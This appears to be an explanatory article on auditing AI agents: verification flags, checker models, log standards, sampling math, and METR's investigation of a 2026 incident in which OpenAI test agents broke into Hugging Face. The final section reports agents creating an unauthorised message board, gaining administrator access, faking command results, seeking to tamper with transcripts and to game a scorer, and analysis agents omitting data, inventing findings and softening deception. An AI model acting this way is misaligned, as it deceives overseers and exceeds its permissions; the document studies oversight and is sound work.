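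| Verification | Flags for broken rules, results of repeating the run | Two rents found: yes. Same period: **no**. |

The supervisor can sort the 31 recommendations by failed checks and start with the six that compared different periods. But this works only if somebody thought to write a check for dates. Otherwise, the packet would contain evidence of the problem, but nothing would direct the supervisor to it.

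Chaduvula and colleagues tested the verification part on 50 airline customer-service tasks. They gave a language model the record of each run, without saying whether the agent had succeeded, and had it flag six kinds of problem. The most informative flag marked runs where the agent lost track of the situation, for example by working from outdated details. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. A flag for using a tool incorrectly was more common in successful runs, perhaps because those agents attempted more complicated things.

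Only 16 runs had the most informative flag, and six of them succeeded anyway. The percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22. More importantly for an overseer, the experiment measured whether flags correlate with failure, not whether a person who receives a packet catches more mistakes.

Packets are easier to build if every agent logs its actions in the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, is developing one for AI agents. With a shared format, the office could use the same checks on agents from two suppliers, but it would still have to make sure the format includes the details it needs. Zhao and colleagues point to a draft internet standard that sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. The fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could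 therefore meet the minimum with six entries for "send email" that don't show who received the emails.

### Who checks the summariser?

If nobody has time to read the log, the office can ask another model to review or summarise it. Anthropic's checker, for example, is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own commentary, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic tried including the commentary and the results from the agent's tools, the checker got worse at spotting dangerous actions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

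A second reviewing model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 3% of those actions will get past both. If both are copies of the same model with the same instructions, they may miss nearly the same actions, and the second review then reassures people without catching much more.

Links to the log make a summary easier to check. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes splitting the user's goal into small requirements that someone can verify separately, and building a structured report from the log of what the agent did. For each housing claim, the requirements might be to find two rents, confirm that they cover the same period, and calculate the difference. If the report must cite a log entry for every requirement, readers can see that the entry for comparing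 the dates is missing.

A simple program can confirm that each cited entry exists and contains the quoted words. Deciding whether the entry supports the sentence takes judgement, and leaving that to a model is risky because the models that Dai and colleagues tested overstated the support for their evidence.

Links from the summary to the log can't show what the summary left out. To check for omissions, the supervisor can draw 50 log entries at random, mostly from those the summary doesn't cite, and judge whether a fair summary would have mentioned them. This takes about the same time for a log of 4,000 entries as for one of four million, though it will probably miss an omission that involves only one or two entries.

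### How many records are enough?

The same idea works for whole decisions. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong. If someone draws *n* records at random from a large set, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong decision is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 299 records has a 95% chance of including at least one error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The office doesn't need a bigger sample if it makes a million decisions instead of 10,000, which is why sampling is useful for large systems.

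But the reader may miss some of the errors in front of him. If he recognises a share *r* of them, *e* in the formula becomes *e* × *r*. The last two rows below use the recognition rates of Anthropic's testers, who were judging computer commands, not housing files, so those rows are only illustrations.

| Errors the reader recognises | Records needed for a 95% chance of recognising one |
|---|---|
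| All | 299 |
| Half | 598 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 2,202 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 5,990 |

A bigger sample also tires the reader more, which lowers *r* and so increases the number of records needed. Giving several people short batches would probably be better.

The recognition rate also affects what a clean result means. If a reader who recognises every error finds none in 299 records, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong. If the reader recognises only half of errors, the office can be equally confident only that fewer than about 2% are wrong. To estimate a reader's recognition rate, the office can plant known mistakes, as Anthropic did, and put them in copies of files so that nobody's payment is affected.

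Random sampling is bad at finding rare mistakes, even very harmful ones. Suppose two of the office's 10,000 suspensions this year were wrong and led to evictions. A random sample of 299 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that to 95% would mean reading nearly 7,800 files.

For mistakes like these, the office should pick files deliberately. If 200 of the suspended tenants have an eviction hearing coming up, somebody can read all 200 files before the money stops. It also makes sense to pick files when the supplier has just updated the model, when two records conflict, or when a supervisor has approved cases unusually fast.

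The random sample is still worth keeping, because deliberate selection finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to look for. The error rate among the chosen files also doesn't show how common errors are overall. Neither method can find a decision that was never logged.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published technical reports on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, was unusually open in its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about how hard the records were to read. Two people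 from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

They had two main sets of records. The first was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Its 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each transcript and about 70 working years to read them all.

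These records let the investigators trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They established that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their test, more than to steal the answers. This conclusion relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees with METR that an internal research model was mainly responsible, though METR's findings partly informed that report.

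The way OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

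To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. This was a sensible check, but 100 messages are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 to agents in the set, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that those agents wrote more than about 97% of the messages.

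At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that an agent had faked. The investigators found only fakes that were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, so they may have been able to edit it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much.

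The investigators couldn't read the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. The analysis agents left a lot of data out of an early chart, and one of them invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could easily check.

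The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators asked another to review the incident, it said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the act. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

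Some of the figures depend on what the analysis agents were told to count. They found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier counts, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50%.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also says it wanted companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls while drafting.

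A thorough investigation would need more access than this. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to search the training data and run every model involved in an incident. In this case, OpenAI had blocked access to the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model in a similar situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently.
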